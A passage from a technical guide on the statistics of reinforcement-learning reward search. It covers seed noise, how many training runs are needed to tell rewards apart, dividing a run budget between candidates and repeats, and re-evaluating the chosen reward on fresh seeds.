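Seed luck cannot explain the largest gaps between tuning and test results. On Acrobot, DEHB's configurations averaged 79 steps on five tuning seeds and 465 on the test seeds. Attempts are cut off at 500 steps, so 465 is close to complete failure. If successful runs take about 80 steps and failed ones 500, only about one test run in twelve succeeded. At that rate, the chance of succeeding on all five tuning seeds is about four in a million. Either something other than the seed must have differed between tuning and testing, or the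 configurations must have depended on the tuning seeds in a way that this calculation misses by treating runs as independent. The study supports using separate test seeds, but its largest gaps are not a reliable guide to how far a reward's score will fall.

In another experiment, Eimer and colleagues tuned algorithms for simulated walking robots and video games on five seeds, tested them on ten new ones, and again found large gaps between tuning and test results. On the walking tasks, random search with a budget of 64 runs overfitted to its tuning seeds. This agrees with the theory for reward searches, in which the winner's score becomes more inflated as more candidates are tried.

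### Selecting the search method

Researchers can also try many versions of the search method and keep the one that finds the best rewards. Luck then affects both each search's choice of reward and the researchers' choice of method. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* developed ERA-U, one of its two new methods, this way.

The team started from RDA, the published method that judges policies from video frames, and tried 24 configurations on four robot-arm tasks: picking and placing, pushing, inserting a peg and opening a drawer. Each configuration ran on three to seven seeds, each a complete reward search. The team stopped at the 24th, which beat RDA's success rate by 0.21 (95% interval 0.11 to 0.32) and became ERA-U.

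The interval is calculated as if ERA-U were the only configuration tried. Its width implies a standard error of about 0.05. If all 24 configurations were no better than RDA, the best of them would still lead by about 0.10 on average. ERA-U's lead of 0.21 is well above that, so it is probably a real improvement, but the true margin is likely to be smaller. The team also stopped searching once a configuration scored high, which adds to the bias.

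Earlier steps of the climb show how unreliable such leads can be. The 20th configuration, which asked the language model to describe its design before writing the code, led RDA by 0.13. It also included a check, based on expert demonstrations, meant to screen out bad rewards before training. The check had rejected none of roughly 600 candidates, so the team removed it, and the lead dropped to 0.01. The check also gave information to the language models that wrote and judged the rewards, so removing it may have done some harm. But the intervals for the two configurations overlap widely, and luck could explain most of the drop.

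The team then compared ERA-U with ERA-S and the published methods on 21 tasks. ERA-S has the same design as ERA-U but ranks candidates by the environment's own reward instead of the video rating. ERA-S came first and ERA-U second. To check whether this depended on the tasks used in development, the team repeated the ranking without the four tasks of the climb, and again without all seven tasks it lists as used at any point in development. ERA-S and ERA-U kept their places both times.

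This is a stronger check than rerunning the searches on the same four tasks would have been. Scores on the excluded tasks no longer count, so ERA-U's place near the top cannot be due to luck on those tasks or to a design that happened to suit them. ERA-S's success adds some support, because the team did not tune it separately.

The check may be incomplete. A separate experiment on 30 design choices also used two window tasks from the robot-arm collection, and Hopper and Reacher from another collection, and all four remain in the smallest ranking. One of the choices that did best in that experiment, keeping the checkpoint with the highest return under the candidate's own reward, is part of ERA-U. If the experiment influenced ERA-U's design, those four tasks were not fully independent of that design.

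The rankings are also based only on which method scored higher in each pair of searches, so they confirm the order of the methods but not the margin of 0.21. They don't remove the luck within each search either, where ERA-U and most of its rivals still pick the best of 40 trained policies.

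## How many seeds are needed to tell two rewards apart?

With seed noise of 15 percentage points, as in the robot-arm example, a designer needs about 35 training runs per reward to reliably detect a true difference of 10 points, and about 141 to detect a difference of 5 points. Researchers commonly use three to ten runs, which can be enough to tell a reward that works from one that fails. When two rewards are similar, the better one will still score higher more often than not, but a designer can seldom prove from so few runs that it is better.

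### The power calculation

The mean score over n independent runs has a standard deviation of σ/√n, called the standard error. With σ = 0.15 and five runs, it is 0.067. The difference between two such means includes the noise from both, so its standard error is larger, σ√(2/n), or 0.095 here.

A statistical test declares a difference when the gap between the means is larger than luck would plausibly produce. The designer fixes two probabilities in advance. The significance level is the chance of declaring a difference when the true values are equal, usually 5%. The power is the chance of declaring one when the true values differ by a stated amount d, usually 80%. At the 5% level, the gap has to exceed z₁ = 1.96 standard errors in either direction. For 80% of gaps to clear that threshold, d must lie another z₂ = 0.84 standard errors above it:

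d = (z₁ + z₂) × σ√(2/n)

Solving for the number of runs per reward gives

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ²/d²

For σ = 0.15 and d = 0.10, this is 2 × 7.85 × 0.0225 / 0.01, or about 35. Halving d quadruples the number, to about 141.

The formula treats σ as known, but designers usually have to estimate it from the same few runs, which widens the intervals. According to Patterson and colleagues, a 95% interval around a mean extends 4.30 standard errors on each side with three runs and 2.26 with ten, compared with 1.96 when σ is known. The table accounts for having to estimate σ and again assumes that its true value is 0.15.

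| Runs per reward | Standard error of each mean | 95% interval around each mean | True difference detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.087 | ±0.37 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.067 | ±0.19 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.047 | ±0.11 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.034 | ±0.07 | 0.14 |
| 50 | 0.021 | ±0.04 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.015 | ±0.03 | 0.06 |

With five runs per reward, a true difference of 0.10 has only about a 15% chance of reaching significance. The measured difference has to be about 0.22 to be significant, unless the runs happen to vary unusually little. A significant difference in such a small comparison therefore tends to be about twice the true difference or more. Reporting only significant differences selects for lucky results, as does choosing the reward with the best measured score.

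If the results of runs that share a seed have correlation ρ, the designer can compare the rewards seed by seed, which multiplies the required number of runs by 1 − ρ. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce 35 runs to 18.

### Estimating the noise from a few runs

The formula requires a value for σ, which a small pilot study estimates poorly. If the true σ is 0.15, the standard deviation of five runs will fall between 0.05 and 0.25 in 95% of pilots. Since n depends on σ², the calculated n for a difference of 0.10 could then be as low as 4 runs or as high as 98. A pilot of 20 runs narrows that range to between 17 and 61.

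In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) give an example in which the true difference between two algorithms is 0.9σ, where σ is the standard deviation across runs. Their one-sided test needs 17 runs per algorithm, but someone who underestimates σ by 40% would calculate that 7 are enough. About one in six five-run pilots underestimates σ by at least that much. Colas et al. recommend a pilot of at least 20 runs, followed by more runs than the calculation prescribes.

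Few designers can spare 20 runs of one reward just to measure its noise, but they can estimate the noise from the runs in their search. Sixteen candidates with three runs each give a pooled estimate of σ that is more precise than one from a 20-run pilot. This works only if the candidates are about equally noisy, because pooling would hide an erratic reward among steady ones.

### Results with two peaks

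The power formula and the usual t-test, which compares a gap between means with its estimated standard error, both assume roughly bell-shaped results. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, checked this with 100 runs each of PPO and SAC, another standard algorithm, on 59 simulated control tasks. Only about 32% of the distributions were compatible with a bell curve. With 100 runs, their test detects even mild departures, so the rest were not necessarily badly distorted, but some were. On a pendulum swing-up task, for example, 30% of the PPO runs failed and scored near zero, outside the range of one standard deviation either side of the mean.

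Two-peaked results cause trouble first by being noisy. The erratic rewards in the earlier example, which score 1.00 or 0.10 with equal probability, have a σ of 0.45. To detect their disadvantage of 0.15 against a reward that always scores 0.70, a designer would need about 71 runs of each. (When the noise levels differ, σ₁² + σ₂² replaces 2σ² in the formula.)

A small sample may also miss one of the peaks, which leaves the designer with a narrow interval in the wrong place. If 30% of runs fail, five runs include no failure 17% of the time.

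Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, simulated thousands of comparisons to measure how often common tests falsely detect a difference. The t-test was fairly reliable. Its false-positive rate was somewhat above 5% when results had two peaks and there were fewer than ten runs, and about 10% when one set of results was heavily skewed, regardless of the number of runs. They recommend Welch's t-test, which allows for unequal noise, with a stricter significance level such as 1%.

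Rank tests, which replace each score with its place in the combined order, are poorly suited to choosing a reward, although textbooks often recommend them for data that do not follow a bell curve. A reward's true value is a mean, so the choice depends on average scores rather than ranks. In the example, an erratic reward outscores a steady one in exactly half of all pairings, so there is no difference for a rank test to detect, even though the true values are 0.15 apart. Rank tests also had a false-alarm rate above 10% at every sample size in the simulations when the results were two-peaked with unequal spreads.

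Another alternative is the bootstrap, which draws n scores at random from the n observed runs, allowing repeats, takes their mean, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of those means form the interval. The bootstrap assumes no particular shape for the distribution, but it treats the observed runs as the whole distribution. With five runs, the interval is only about two thirds as wide as the t-test's, so it misses the true mean too often. Colas and colleagues advised against the bootstrap below 20 runs in the 2018 paper, and below 50 in the later one.

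### How the advice developed

Most of the well-known advice on seeds dates from 2017 to 2023 and is about comparing learning algorithms, but the same statistics apply to comparing rewards.

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained the algorithm TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and plotted the average of each. The two curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test gave p = 0.0016, meaning that a gap this large would be very rare if only luck separated the groups. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so this one split doesn't show how often seeds alone produce such a large gap.

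Henderson and colleagues had shown that two groups of runs can look convincingly different by chance. A year later, Colas and colleagues measured how often this happens by repeatedly drawing two groups from 42 runs of a single algorithm and testing for a difference. With groups of five, Welch's t-test gave a false positive slightly more than 5% of the time, close to the intended rate, while the bootstrap did so about 10% of the time. A suitable test therefore keeps false positives under control, but it misses most real differences.

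Henderson and colleagues declined to recommend a fixed number of runs, because the number needed depends on the task. They suggested raising all the scores in a sample by 25% and using the bootstrap to check how often a test would detect the increase. Five runs were enough for TRPO on Hopper, a one-legged robot, but not for less stable combinations of algorithm and task.

In their 2019 paper, Colas and colleagues estimated that it takes about 100 runs to detect a difference of 0.5σ, 20 for 1σ, and 5 to 10 for 2σ. The first figure is higher than the 63 runs given by the formula because they simulated 50 runs (69% power) and 100 runs (94%) but nothing in between. They also trained SAC and another algorithm, TD3, 192 times each on HalfCheetah. SAC was better by 0.93σ, and they found that detecting this difference took 10 to 15 runs of each algorithm, while the formula gives 18.

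In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) studied how much a trained agent's score varies in testing. They trained three algorithms on five Atari video games with ten seeds each, then had every trained agent play 100 games. A single agent's scores were often widely spread or had two peaks. On Q*bert, one algorithm's average score was among the scores its agents got least often. A designer who tests each agent on only a few games can therefore mistake luck in testing for a difference between seeds.

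Testing each agent on more episodes takes little compute and reduces the number of training runs needed, because evaluation luck adds to σ. Suppose training luck has a standard deviation of 0.10 and agents succeed about 80% of the time. With ten test episodes per agent, the combined noise is 0.16, and detecting a difference of 0.10 takes about 41 runs per reward. With 100 episodes, the noise falls to 0.11, and detecting the same difference takes about 18 runs per reward.

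In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues studied comparisons across many tasks. They ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games with little training time, then drew small samples from those runs to imitate typical studies. The usual summary, the median score across games, changed so much between samples that the published order of two algorithms was probably wrong. Small samples also biased the median. For one algorithm, using 5 runs instead of 100 raised the expected median by 0.03, more than a third of its 0.08 lead over a rival. Reliable medians took 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers believed were enough.

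Since few researchers could do that many runs, Agarwal and colleagues proposed two ways to get more information from a handful. The first is the interquartile mean, which pools the scores from all tasks, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. Detecting a given improvement takes far fewer runs with this measure than with the median. The second is a bootstrap that resamples the runs separately within each task and then combines the tasks. With 26 games, ten runs per game provide 260 scores, and the resulting confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should.

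Neither proposal helps much with choosing a reward for one task. There are no other tasks to pool, and the interquartile mean can discard the results that matter. If a reward leads to full success in 80% of runs and complete failure in the rest, all the failures fall in the lowest quarter, which the interquartile mean leaves out. The result is 1.00, the same as for a reward that never fails. Patterson and colleagues object for a similar reason: deep Q-learning occasionally failed catastrophically in nearly every environment they tried.

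In their PuddleWorld test, where about one run in twenty went badly wrong, Patterson and colleagues found that 20 runs gave accurate bootstrap intervals and 30 gave an accurate mean. These numbers are optimistic as a rule of thumb. If each run has a 5% chance of failure, 20 runs will include no failures 36% of the time, and 30 runs will include none 21% of the time. A designer who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure needs 59 runs. A more cautious interval, which makes hardly any assumptions, contained the true mean after only ten runs, but it was so wide that telling two algorithms apart took up to 1,000 runs, compared with 30 for the bootstrap.

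### What researchers do now

The advice has changed how researchers report results more than how many runs they do. According to Tanaka and Mahmood, the bootstrap interval for the interquartile mean has become one of the most popular measures of uncertainty. They argue that, as a side effect, many papers now report the precision of an average over tasks and neglect how much the runs on any one task vary. More runs shrink the standard error but not the spread of the results. Tanaka and Mahmood propose reporting the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the runs, as a percentage of the possible range.

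Reward-search papers still commonly retrain each winning reward five times, from Eureka in 2023 to R2E and ARBO in 2026. Metoyer's 20 runs per task are an exception. Five runs on each of 20 tasks can show that one search method beats another overall, but they give little evidence about which of two similar rewards is better on a given task.

Tanaka and Mahmood also found that adding normalization layers to the neural network, which keep its internal signals on a steady scale, made PPO's results less variable but had little effect on the variability of SAC's. Reducing σ by a third cuts the number of runs needed by more than half. However, such a change also alters the learning context, which may change which reward is better.

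### Seed noise when training language models

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning often judge a new reward from one run. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) applies the power formula to this setting. With the guide's seed noise of 0.05, detecting a gain of 5 percentage points takes 16 runs per variant, a gain of 3 points takes 44, and a gain of 2 points takes 99.

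The noise differs greatly between experiments. Ahmadi and colleagues' results with arithmetic rewards had a standard deviation of only 0.013 across three runs. With so little noise, one or two runs are enough to show the gain of about 0.17 from their best ensemble over training without the discovered rewards, but confirming the winner's lead of 0.006 over the runner-up would take about 74 runs of each. In Mendi and Bent's experiment on when an assistant should speak, the two rewards' averages differed by 0.056, only about one standard error. Detecting a difference that small would take about 23 runs per reward at their noise level. All these noise estimates are rough, since two come from three runs each and Verma's experiments used only one or a few graphics processors. The estimates don't establish how noisy training is for the largest models.

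Verma describes having to withdraw an early conclusion, based on one run, that storing a model's weights in 4 bits instead of 16 did not reduce its quality. The claim did not hold up under the seed calculation. Seed noise was about three times lower in the 4-bit setting, which cut the number of runs needed for the same claim from 56 to about 7.

Tests with few questions add further noise. One of Verma's checkpoints scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions and 55.6% on a set of 500. At scores near 50%, the 95% interval is about ±16 points with 36 questions and ±4.4 with 500. Verma accepts a single run as evidence for quantities measured many times during that run, such as processing speed, but not for a small gain in accuracy from training.

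### Comparing many candidates

The calculations so far assume that the designer chose the two rewards before seeing any scores. A batch of sixteen rewards has 120 possible pairs, so if all the rewards were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would still produce six false positives on average. The top scorer is likely to appear in several of them.

The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but raises the number of runs. With σ = 0.15:

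| Comparisons planned | Runs per reward to detect 0.10 | Runs per reward to detect 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pair | 35 | 141 |
| 15 candidates, each against the incumbent | 64 | 257 |
| All 120 pairs among 16 candidates | 86 | 344 |

Testing every pair for differences of 0.10 would therefore take almost 1,400 training runs. Patterson and colleagues suggest planning fewer comparisons. For example, a designer might decide in advance to test only whether a new reward term improves the current reward. Correcting the significance level also leaves the winner's score inflated.

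### A good choice needs fewer runs than a proof

A designer who only has to pick one of two rewards doesn't need a statistically significant difference. If the rewards are equally noisy and nothing else favours either, the best available choice is the one with the higher observed mean. The next table shows how this rule performs for a true difference of 0.05, again with σ = 0.15.

| Runs per reward | Chance of a significant result in favour of the better reward | Chance that the better reward has the higher mean | Average loss from wrong choices |
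|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7% | 70% | 0.015 |
| 10 | 10% | 77% | 0.011 |
| 20 | 18% | 85% | 0.007 |
| 50 | 38% | 95% | 0.002 |
| 141 | 80% | 99.7% | 0.0001 |

Thirteen runs per reward are enough to pick the better one 80% of the time, compared with 141 to demonstrate a difference with 80% power. The average loss from choosing between two equally noisy rewards is also small, at most 0.016 with five runs each and 0.036 with one run each, whatever the true difference is.

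A test at the 5% level is designed to prevent false claims. That suits a researcher who wants to publish that one kind of reward is better, or a team that would have to repeat expensive safety checks before replacing a reward already in use. In the middle of a search, requiring significance would mostly keep the current reward in place. It is more useful then to ask how to divide a fixed number of runs among many candidates.

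### When three to five seeds are enough

Researchers who use three to five seeds usually defend the practice by saying that more would take too much computing time. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games, under the standard protocol, take over 1,000 days of computing on a graphics processor. The other defence is that important improvements are large enough to detect with so few seeds.

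Some rewards differ enough that a few runs can tell them apart. If one reward never teaches the task and another succeeds 60% of the time with σ = 0.15, three runs of each will nearly always reveal the difference. Such comparisons are common early in a search, when many candidates fail outright. Three runs are less likely to be enough in later rounds, which often compare revisions of the same reward. Three to five runs are also too few to reliably find a failure that occurs once in twenty runs, even if the usual results are excellent.

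The argument requires a reason other than the search score to expect a large effect. In the robot-arm example, the winner of a single-run search leads the batch average by 0.28. A designer who enters that figure in the power formula will conclude that five runs are enough to confirm the lead over an average candidate. But the winner's real lead is only 0.028 on average, and detecting it would take about 450 runs per reward.

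## Is it better to try more rewards or to repeat the same ones?

A designer with 80 training runs, the number in one Eureka search, can train one agent on each of 80 rewards, 20 agents on each of four, or anything in between. Trying more rewards raises the chance that one of them is very good, but it leaves fewer runs for each, so the designer is less likely to pick that one. At the noise level in the robot-arm example, an even split works best with eight to 20 rewards. Screening many rewards with one run each and then repeating the promising ones works even better. But when good rewards are rare and far better than the rest, it is best to try 80 rewards once each.

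### Splitting 80 runs

With a budget of B runs, K candidates get n = B/K runs each. The earlier formula gives the winner's real lead over the average candidate:

real lead = κs² / √(s² + σ²/n)

Adding candidates raises κ, the expected maximum of K standard normal draws, while adding runs shrinks the denominator. For s = 0.05, σ = 0.15 and B = 80, the possible splits compare as follows:

| Candidates | Runs each | Real lead of the winner | Overstatement of its score |
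|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 | 0.038 | 0.345 |
| 40 | 2 | 0.046 | 0.207 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.052 | 0.117 |
| 16 | 5 | 0.053 | 0.095 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.053 | 0.059 |
| 8 | 10 | 0.052 | 0.046 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.043 | 0.019 |

The real lead hardly changes between eight and twenty candidates because the gain from trying more candidates nearly cancels the loss from running each one fewer times. Going from eight candidates to sixteen raises κ by 24%, but cutting the runs per candidate from ten to five lowers the rest of the formula by 18%. Going from 40 candidates to 80 raises κ by only 12% and lowers the rest by 26%, so the designer ends up with a worse reward.

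The splits that find the best rewards still inflate their scores. The least inflated score in the table comes from testing only four candidates, but the winner of that search is worse. Testing ten candidates with eight runs each is better than testing sixteen with five, because it finds an equally good reward and overstates its value by less. The extra runs per candidate also give the designer a better chance of noticing a reward that sometimes fails.

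### When single runs are enough

The best split between candidates and repeats depends mainly on the ratio of the seed noise, σ, to the spread of true values, s. With a budget of 80 runs, it is best to try 8 candidates with 10 runs each if σ is six times s, and 40 candidates with 2 runs each if the two are equal. Once σ falls below about 0.84s, it is best to try 80 candidates once each. A larger budget should add both candidates and repeats. With 800 runs and the noise of the example, the best split is about 50 candidates with 16 runs each.

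The case for single runs is stronger when most rewards fail. Suppose that one reward in twenty works, with a true value of 0.70 and a seed noise of 0.15, and that the others always score zero. Sixteen candidates include at least one working reward only 56% of the time, so however carefully the designer tests them, the winner's true value averages 0.39. With 40 candidates it averages 0.61, and with 80 it averages 0.69. A single run is enough to recognize a working reward. With 80 candidates, though, the winner's score is about 0.14 too high, because it is the highest score among about four working rewards.

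In practice, rewards can differ in quality by far more than the seed noise. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *ORSO*, trained five agents with each of 96 rewards that a language model had written for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The average scores ranged from 0.00 to 10.24. Their table implies that the spread of true values is about 3.1 and the seed noise is between 0.7 and 1.0, depending on how they calculated their confidence intervals. At that ratio, a designer choosing from all 96 should not repeat runs of the same reward.

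The best rewards are much harder to tell apart. The top sixteen averages lie between 9.16 and 10.24, with a standard deviation of 0.33, while the seed noise in a single run of one of these rewards is about 0.5 to 0.7. One run per reward would separate the good rewards from the bad ones but would rank the good ones in nearly random order. This suggests using the first part of the budget to try many candidates and the rest to repeat the best of them.

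### Screening first and repeating later

In a two-stage version of the example, the designer trains one agent on each of 40 rewards, keeps the eight with the highest scores, and trains five more agents on each of those, for a total of 80 runs. The designer then picks the one of these eight with the highest mean over its six runs. The winner's real lead is about 0.062, compared with 0.053 for the best single-stage split. A single-stage search would need about 140 runs to do as well. These figures assume that true values and noise follow bell curves, that every reward has the same σ, and that every run lasts the full training time and uses its own seed.

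The number of reward functions kept matters little between four and ten. Dividing the remaining 40 runs among them gives a real lead of 0.061 to 0.063 across that range.

Successive halving repeats the screening several times. The designer gives every candidate a small number of runs, drops the worse half, roughly doubles the runs for each remaining candidate, and continues until one or two remain. Each round uses about the same number of runs in total because fewer candidates get more runs each. With 80 runs, a designer could test each of 20 rewards once, the best ten two more times each, the best five four more times each, and the best two ten more times each.

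| Design, 80 runs in total | Real lead | Overstatement of the mean over all the winner's runs |
|---|---|---|
| 16 rewards, 5 runs each | 0.053 | 0.095 |
| 40 rewards once, then 5 more runs for the best 8 | 0.062 | 0.093 |
| Successive halving: 20, 10, 5, then 2 rewards | 0.065 | 0.034 |

The figures for the staged designs are approximate. Successive halving finds only a slightly better reward than the two-stage design, but its finalists have 17 runs each, so the winner's score is much less inflated. In the two-stage design, leaving the screening run out of the winner's score reduces the overstatement only from 0.093 to 0.076, because the other five runs also helped decide which survivor won.

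Halving drops a fixed number of candidates per round, even if they are nearly as good as the ones it keeps. In racing, the designer trains every remaining reward on one more seed each round and drops only those that are significantly worse than the current leader. If the agent never learns the task with a reward, racing will usually drop that reward after three runs. But with five runs each and σ = 0.15, a gap has to reach about 0.22 to be significant, and the true values of the sixteen rewards in the example span only about 0.18. A race between them would therefore drop few in its first five rounds and save little training.

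A third approach gives extra runs to the candidates that are hardest to separate from the leader. One rule from research on computer simulation, called optimal computing budget allocation, sets the number of runs for each challenger in proportion to

(noise of the challenger / its gap to the leader)²

If one challenger trails by 0.05 and an equally noisy one by 0.15, the first gets nine times as many runs. The rule also gives more runs to rewards with noisier results, which need them most. But the designer must estimate the gaps and the noise from the same few runs. If an unlucky first run makes a good reward look far behind, the rule will give it hardly any more runs. The designer can limit this problem by starting with several runs of each reward, then adding runs in small batches and recalculating the split after each batch.

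### What a cheap first stage can throw away

The calculations above assume that every run lasts the full training time. Many systems save compute by stopping the runs of weak candidates early, which favors rewards that produce fast learning at the start. A reward that gives a lot of weight to moving the gripper towards an object may produce quick progress that then levels off, while a reward that leads to a better grasp may look useless for the first half of training. If the task metric counts only complete successes, most candidates may still score zero at an early checkpoint, and the choice of which runs to stop is then almost random.

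Some evidence suggests that early results are informative. When Eimer and colleagues averaged over five seeds, good algorithm settings tended to learn quickly and bad ones to deteriorate soon after training began, so the ranking of settings was fairly stable during training. They concluded that tuning methods based on partial runs should work in reinforcement learning. Individual seeds were less consistent, and some crashed or did exceptionally well with settings that were worse on average. A short single run has both the noise of one seed and the uncertainty of incomplete training. Learning speed may also vary more between rewards than between settings of one algorithm.

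Erratic rewards can crowd out steady ones even when the first stage uses full-length runs. The earlier batch had eight steady rewards, which always score 0.70, and eight erratic ones, which score 1.00 in half their runs and 0.10 in the rest. If the designer runs each once and keeps the top four, there is a 64% chance that at least four erratic rewards have a good run and take every place. Repeats in the second stage can then show only that all the finalists are unreliable. If the designer keeps eight, the chance of losing every steady reward falls to 0.4%. A first stage of single runs should therefore keep more candidates than the number of erratic rewards likely to have a good run.

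### How reward searches divide their training

ORSO, a method from Zhang and colleagues, treats the choice among rewards as a bandit problem, in which each reward is a slot machine and each play is a short stretch of training. A language model writes 4, 8 or 16 rewards, and each gets its own untrained policy. At every step, the algorithm picks one reward, trains its policy for one hundredth of a full run, and tests that policy on the task metric. It can abandon a poor reward after a few steps, whereas Eureka would finish the run.

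The researchers compared five rules for picking the next reward. The simplest, explore-then-commit, gives every reward 5% of a full run and spends the rest of the budget on the one with the best average so far. The most successful, D³RB, keeps an estimate of how far each reward's policy falls short of the best achievable. When a reward's results are too poor to fit its estimate, the algorithm doubles the estimate, which cuts that reward's share of future training to about a quarter of what it was. Bad rewards get less and less training, but the algorithm never drops them.

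On six simulated control tasks, with a budget equal to 15 full runs, ORSO's average result was 56% higher than that of a search that trained every reward to the end. Better allocation probably explains much of the gap, since even the simple rules did substantially better than training every reward to the end. But before its search began, ORSO also discarded code that did not run, while the other search often started with many invalid rewards.

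On Ant, the researchers gave ORSO all 96 rewards and a training budget of 15 full runs. Split equally, that budget would have covered about 16% of a run per reward. In repeated searches, the D³RB rule selected the rewards that ranked first, fifth and eighth in the five-seed comparison. Three rules that commit early, including explore-then-commit, depended more on luck in training, and the rewards they selected did no better on average than the human-designed one.

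ORSO doesn't rerun any reward with a new seed. If it chooses a reward 50 times, it trains the same policy for longer, which gives a lot of information about that policy but little about the reward's average over many runs. If the policy for a good reward starts from unlucky network weights, that reward gets less training, and there is no second run to show that the weights were the problem. This matters more to someone who will reuse the reward than to someone who wants the policy. The theoretical guarantee for D³RB also assumes that one reward leads all the others in total performance at every point in training, so it doesn't cover cases where the eventual best reward starts slowly.

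Other researchers use far more repeats. In *WATERFALL*, Triantafyllidis, Christianos and colleagues (2026) start with ten rewards and train each on ten seeds in three environments and on five in a fourth. In the first three, they test the policies after one million steps, mainly to catch early failures, and then every ten million steps up to 100 million. At each checkpoint, a vision-language model compares videos of the policies in pairs, and the system continues, rewrites or abandons each reward.

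For these comparisons, the system uses the middle-ranked seed for each reward, so a reward cannot win because of one exceptional run. But the middle run does not show how often a reward fails, so this method favours a reward that works slightly more than half the time over one that is moderately good every time. In the earlier example, if the ranking reflects how well the agents do the task, an erratic reward can beat the steady ones when about half of its ten runs are good, whereas ranking by the mean would require seven good runs.

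EvoNav searches for crowd-navigation rewards in three stages, each requiring more computation than the last. Zhao and colleagues first evolve eight rewards for ten generations without training any policy. They score each reward by how closely its ranking of recorded trajectories agrees with simple rules, such as preferring success to collision. The second stage has 16 rounds, in each of which they train small policies for 8,000 steps and let the language model revise the rewards. The third stage has three rounds of full training, with ten million steps per policy.

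The robot's success rate was 90.1% with rewards from the first stage alone, 92.9% after the second and 93.2% after the third. With reported uncertainties of about 0.6 points, the third stage, which uses the most compute, had no clear effect on success, although it reduced collisions from 5.9% to 4.5%. Zhao and colleagues argue that the early tests, which use less compute, predict the results of full training because the distributions of scores look similar in all stages. But screening requires the same rewards to score well in each stage, and similar distributions don't show that they do. The procedure they describe also takes all eight rewards through every stage, so it uses the early stages more to improve rewards than to eliminate them.

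Metoyer used a second stage of repeats but gave it only 8% of the runs, whereas the worked example gives it half. Including the search runs when choosing between finalists, as the worked example does, would not have changed the two winners.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared ways to distribute 80 candidate rewards over five rounds. One schedule started wide, with 40 candidates in the first round and five in the last, and another started narrow, with those numbers reversed. The best success rate was 0.01 higher on average when starting narrow (95% interval −0.01 to 0.03). Each candidate got only one run, so the experiment doesn't show whether testing fewer candidates with more runs each would have found better rewards.

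### Populations and incumbents in evolutionary search

In every generation, an evolutionary algorithm has to divide its runs between testing more candidates and repeating runs of each one. Repeats matter less when candidates are lists of numbers, as in Metoyer's search, because similar candidates tend to have similar true values. For example, if raising one reward weight has a roughly linear effect, sixty runs at sixty different values of that weight show the trend about as well as six runs at each of ten values over the same range. CMA-ES benefits because it moves its distribution towards a weighted average of the better candidates, and some of the effects of luck cancel out in that average.

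The argument is weaker for rewards that a language model writes as separate programs, since a run with one reward gives little information about another. It also fails at the end of any search, when the designer has to pick one candidate and can no longer rely on an average.

Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, try many rewards and train once with each. They use CMA-ES to tune rewards for simulated robots that have to cope with changes in physics. In each generation, they try as many rewards as they can train in parallel, because CMA-ES then needs fewer generations. To save compute, they start each run from the previous generation's best policy instead of training from scratch. The first generation starts from a policy trained on the original reward, which they expect to be a reasonable starting point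 if the new rewards are close to the original.

Their algorithm compares rewards only within a generation and returns the best one from the last generation, so a lucky early score cannot block later candidates. Many language-model searches keep old scores. *R^2E* keeps them in its pool, and the two new methods in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* keep the current best reward until a candidate outscores it. In that paper's test of 30 design choices, neither building on the best reward of the whole search nor selecting winners from all rounds showed a clear benefit. Old lucky scores are one possible reason, but the test was too noisy to identify a cause.

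Retraining the incumbent is the obvious remedy, but it causes a new problem if new candidates still get only one run each. In the earlier example, the incumbent has a score of 0.78 and a true value of 0.53. One more run brings its average down to about 0.66. Suppose the next round has eight candidates, each with a true value of 0.50. The chance that at least one of them beats the incumbent is 22% against its old score and 68% against its corrected score. The search would then regularly replace the incumbent with a slightly worse reward, because the incumbent's score has been partly corrected for luck and the new candidates' scores have not.

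To avoid this, the designer can train the incumbent and the best new candidate on the same number of fresh seeds and keep whichever has the higher mean. With four new runs each, a candidate that is really 0.10 better replaces the incumbent 83% of the time, and one that is 0.03 worse replaces it 39% of the time. This takes eight runs per round, as many as the round's eight candidates. Later rounds need fewer new runs if the designer reuses the incumbent's fresh results.

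## How should the chosen reward be re-evaluated and reported?

The score of the reward chosen by a search is partly due to luck. To measure how well the reward works, the designer has to train with it again on seeds that weren't used to choose it. The designer also has to decide whether the new result should describe the reward or the search method that found it, because runs that measure the reward well may be poor evidence about the method.

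### Three seed panels

The cleanest design uses three seed panels, meaning sets of seeds that each serve one purpose. The designer runs the search on the first, retrains a few finalists on the second and picks one of them, then freezes that choice and trains with it on the third. In the robot-arm example (σ = 0.15, s = 0.05), a modest version looks like this:

| Panel | Purpose | Training runs | Average overstatement of the best score |
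|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Pick 3 finalists from 16 rewards | 16 × 5 = 80 | 0.095 |
| Choice | Pick one of the 3 | 3 × 10 = 30 | about 0.03 |
| Final | Measure the chosen reward | 10 | 0 |

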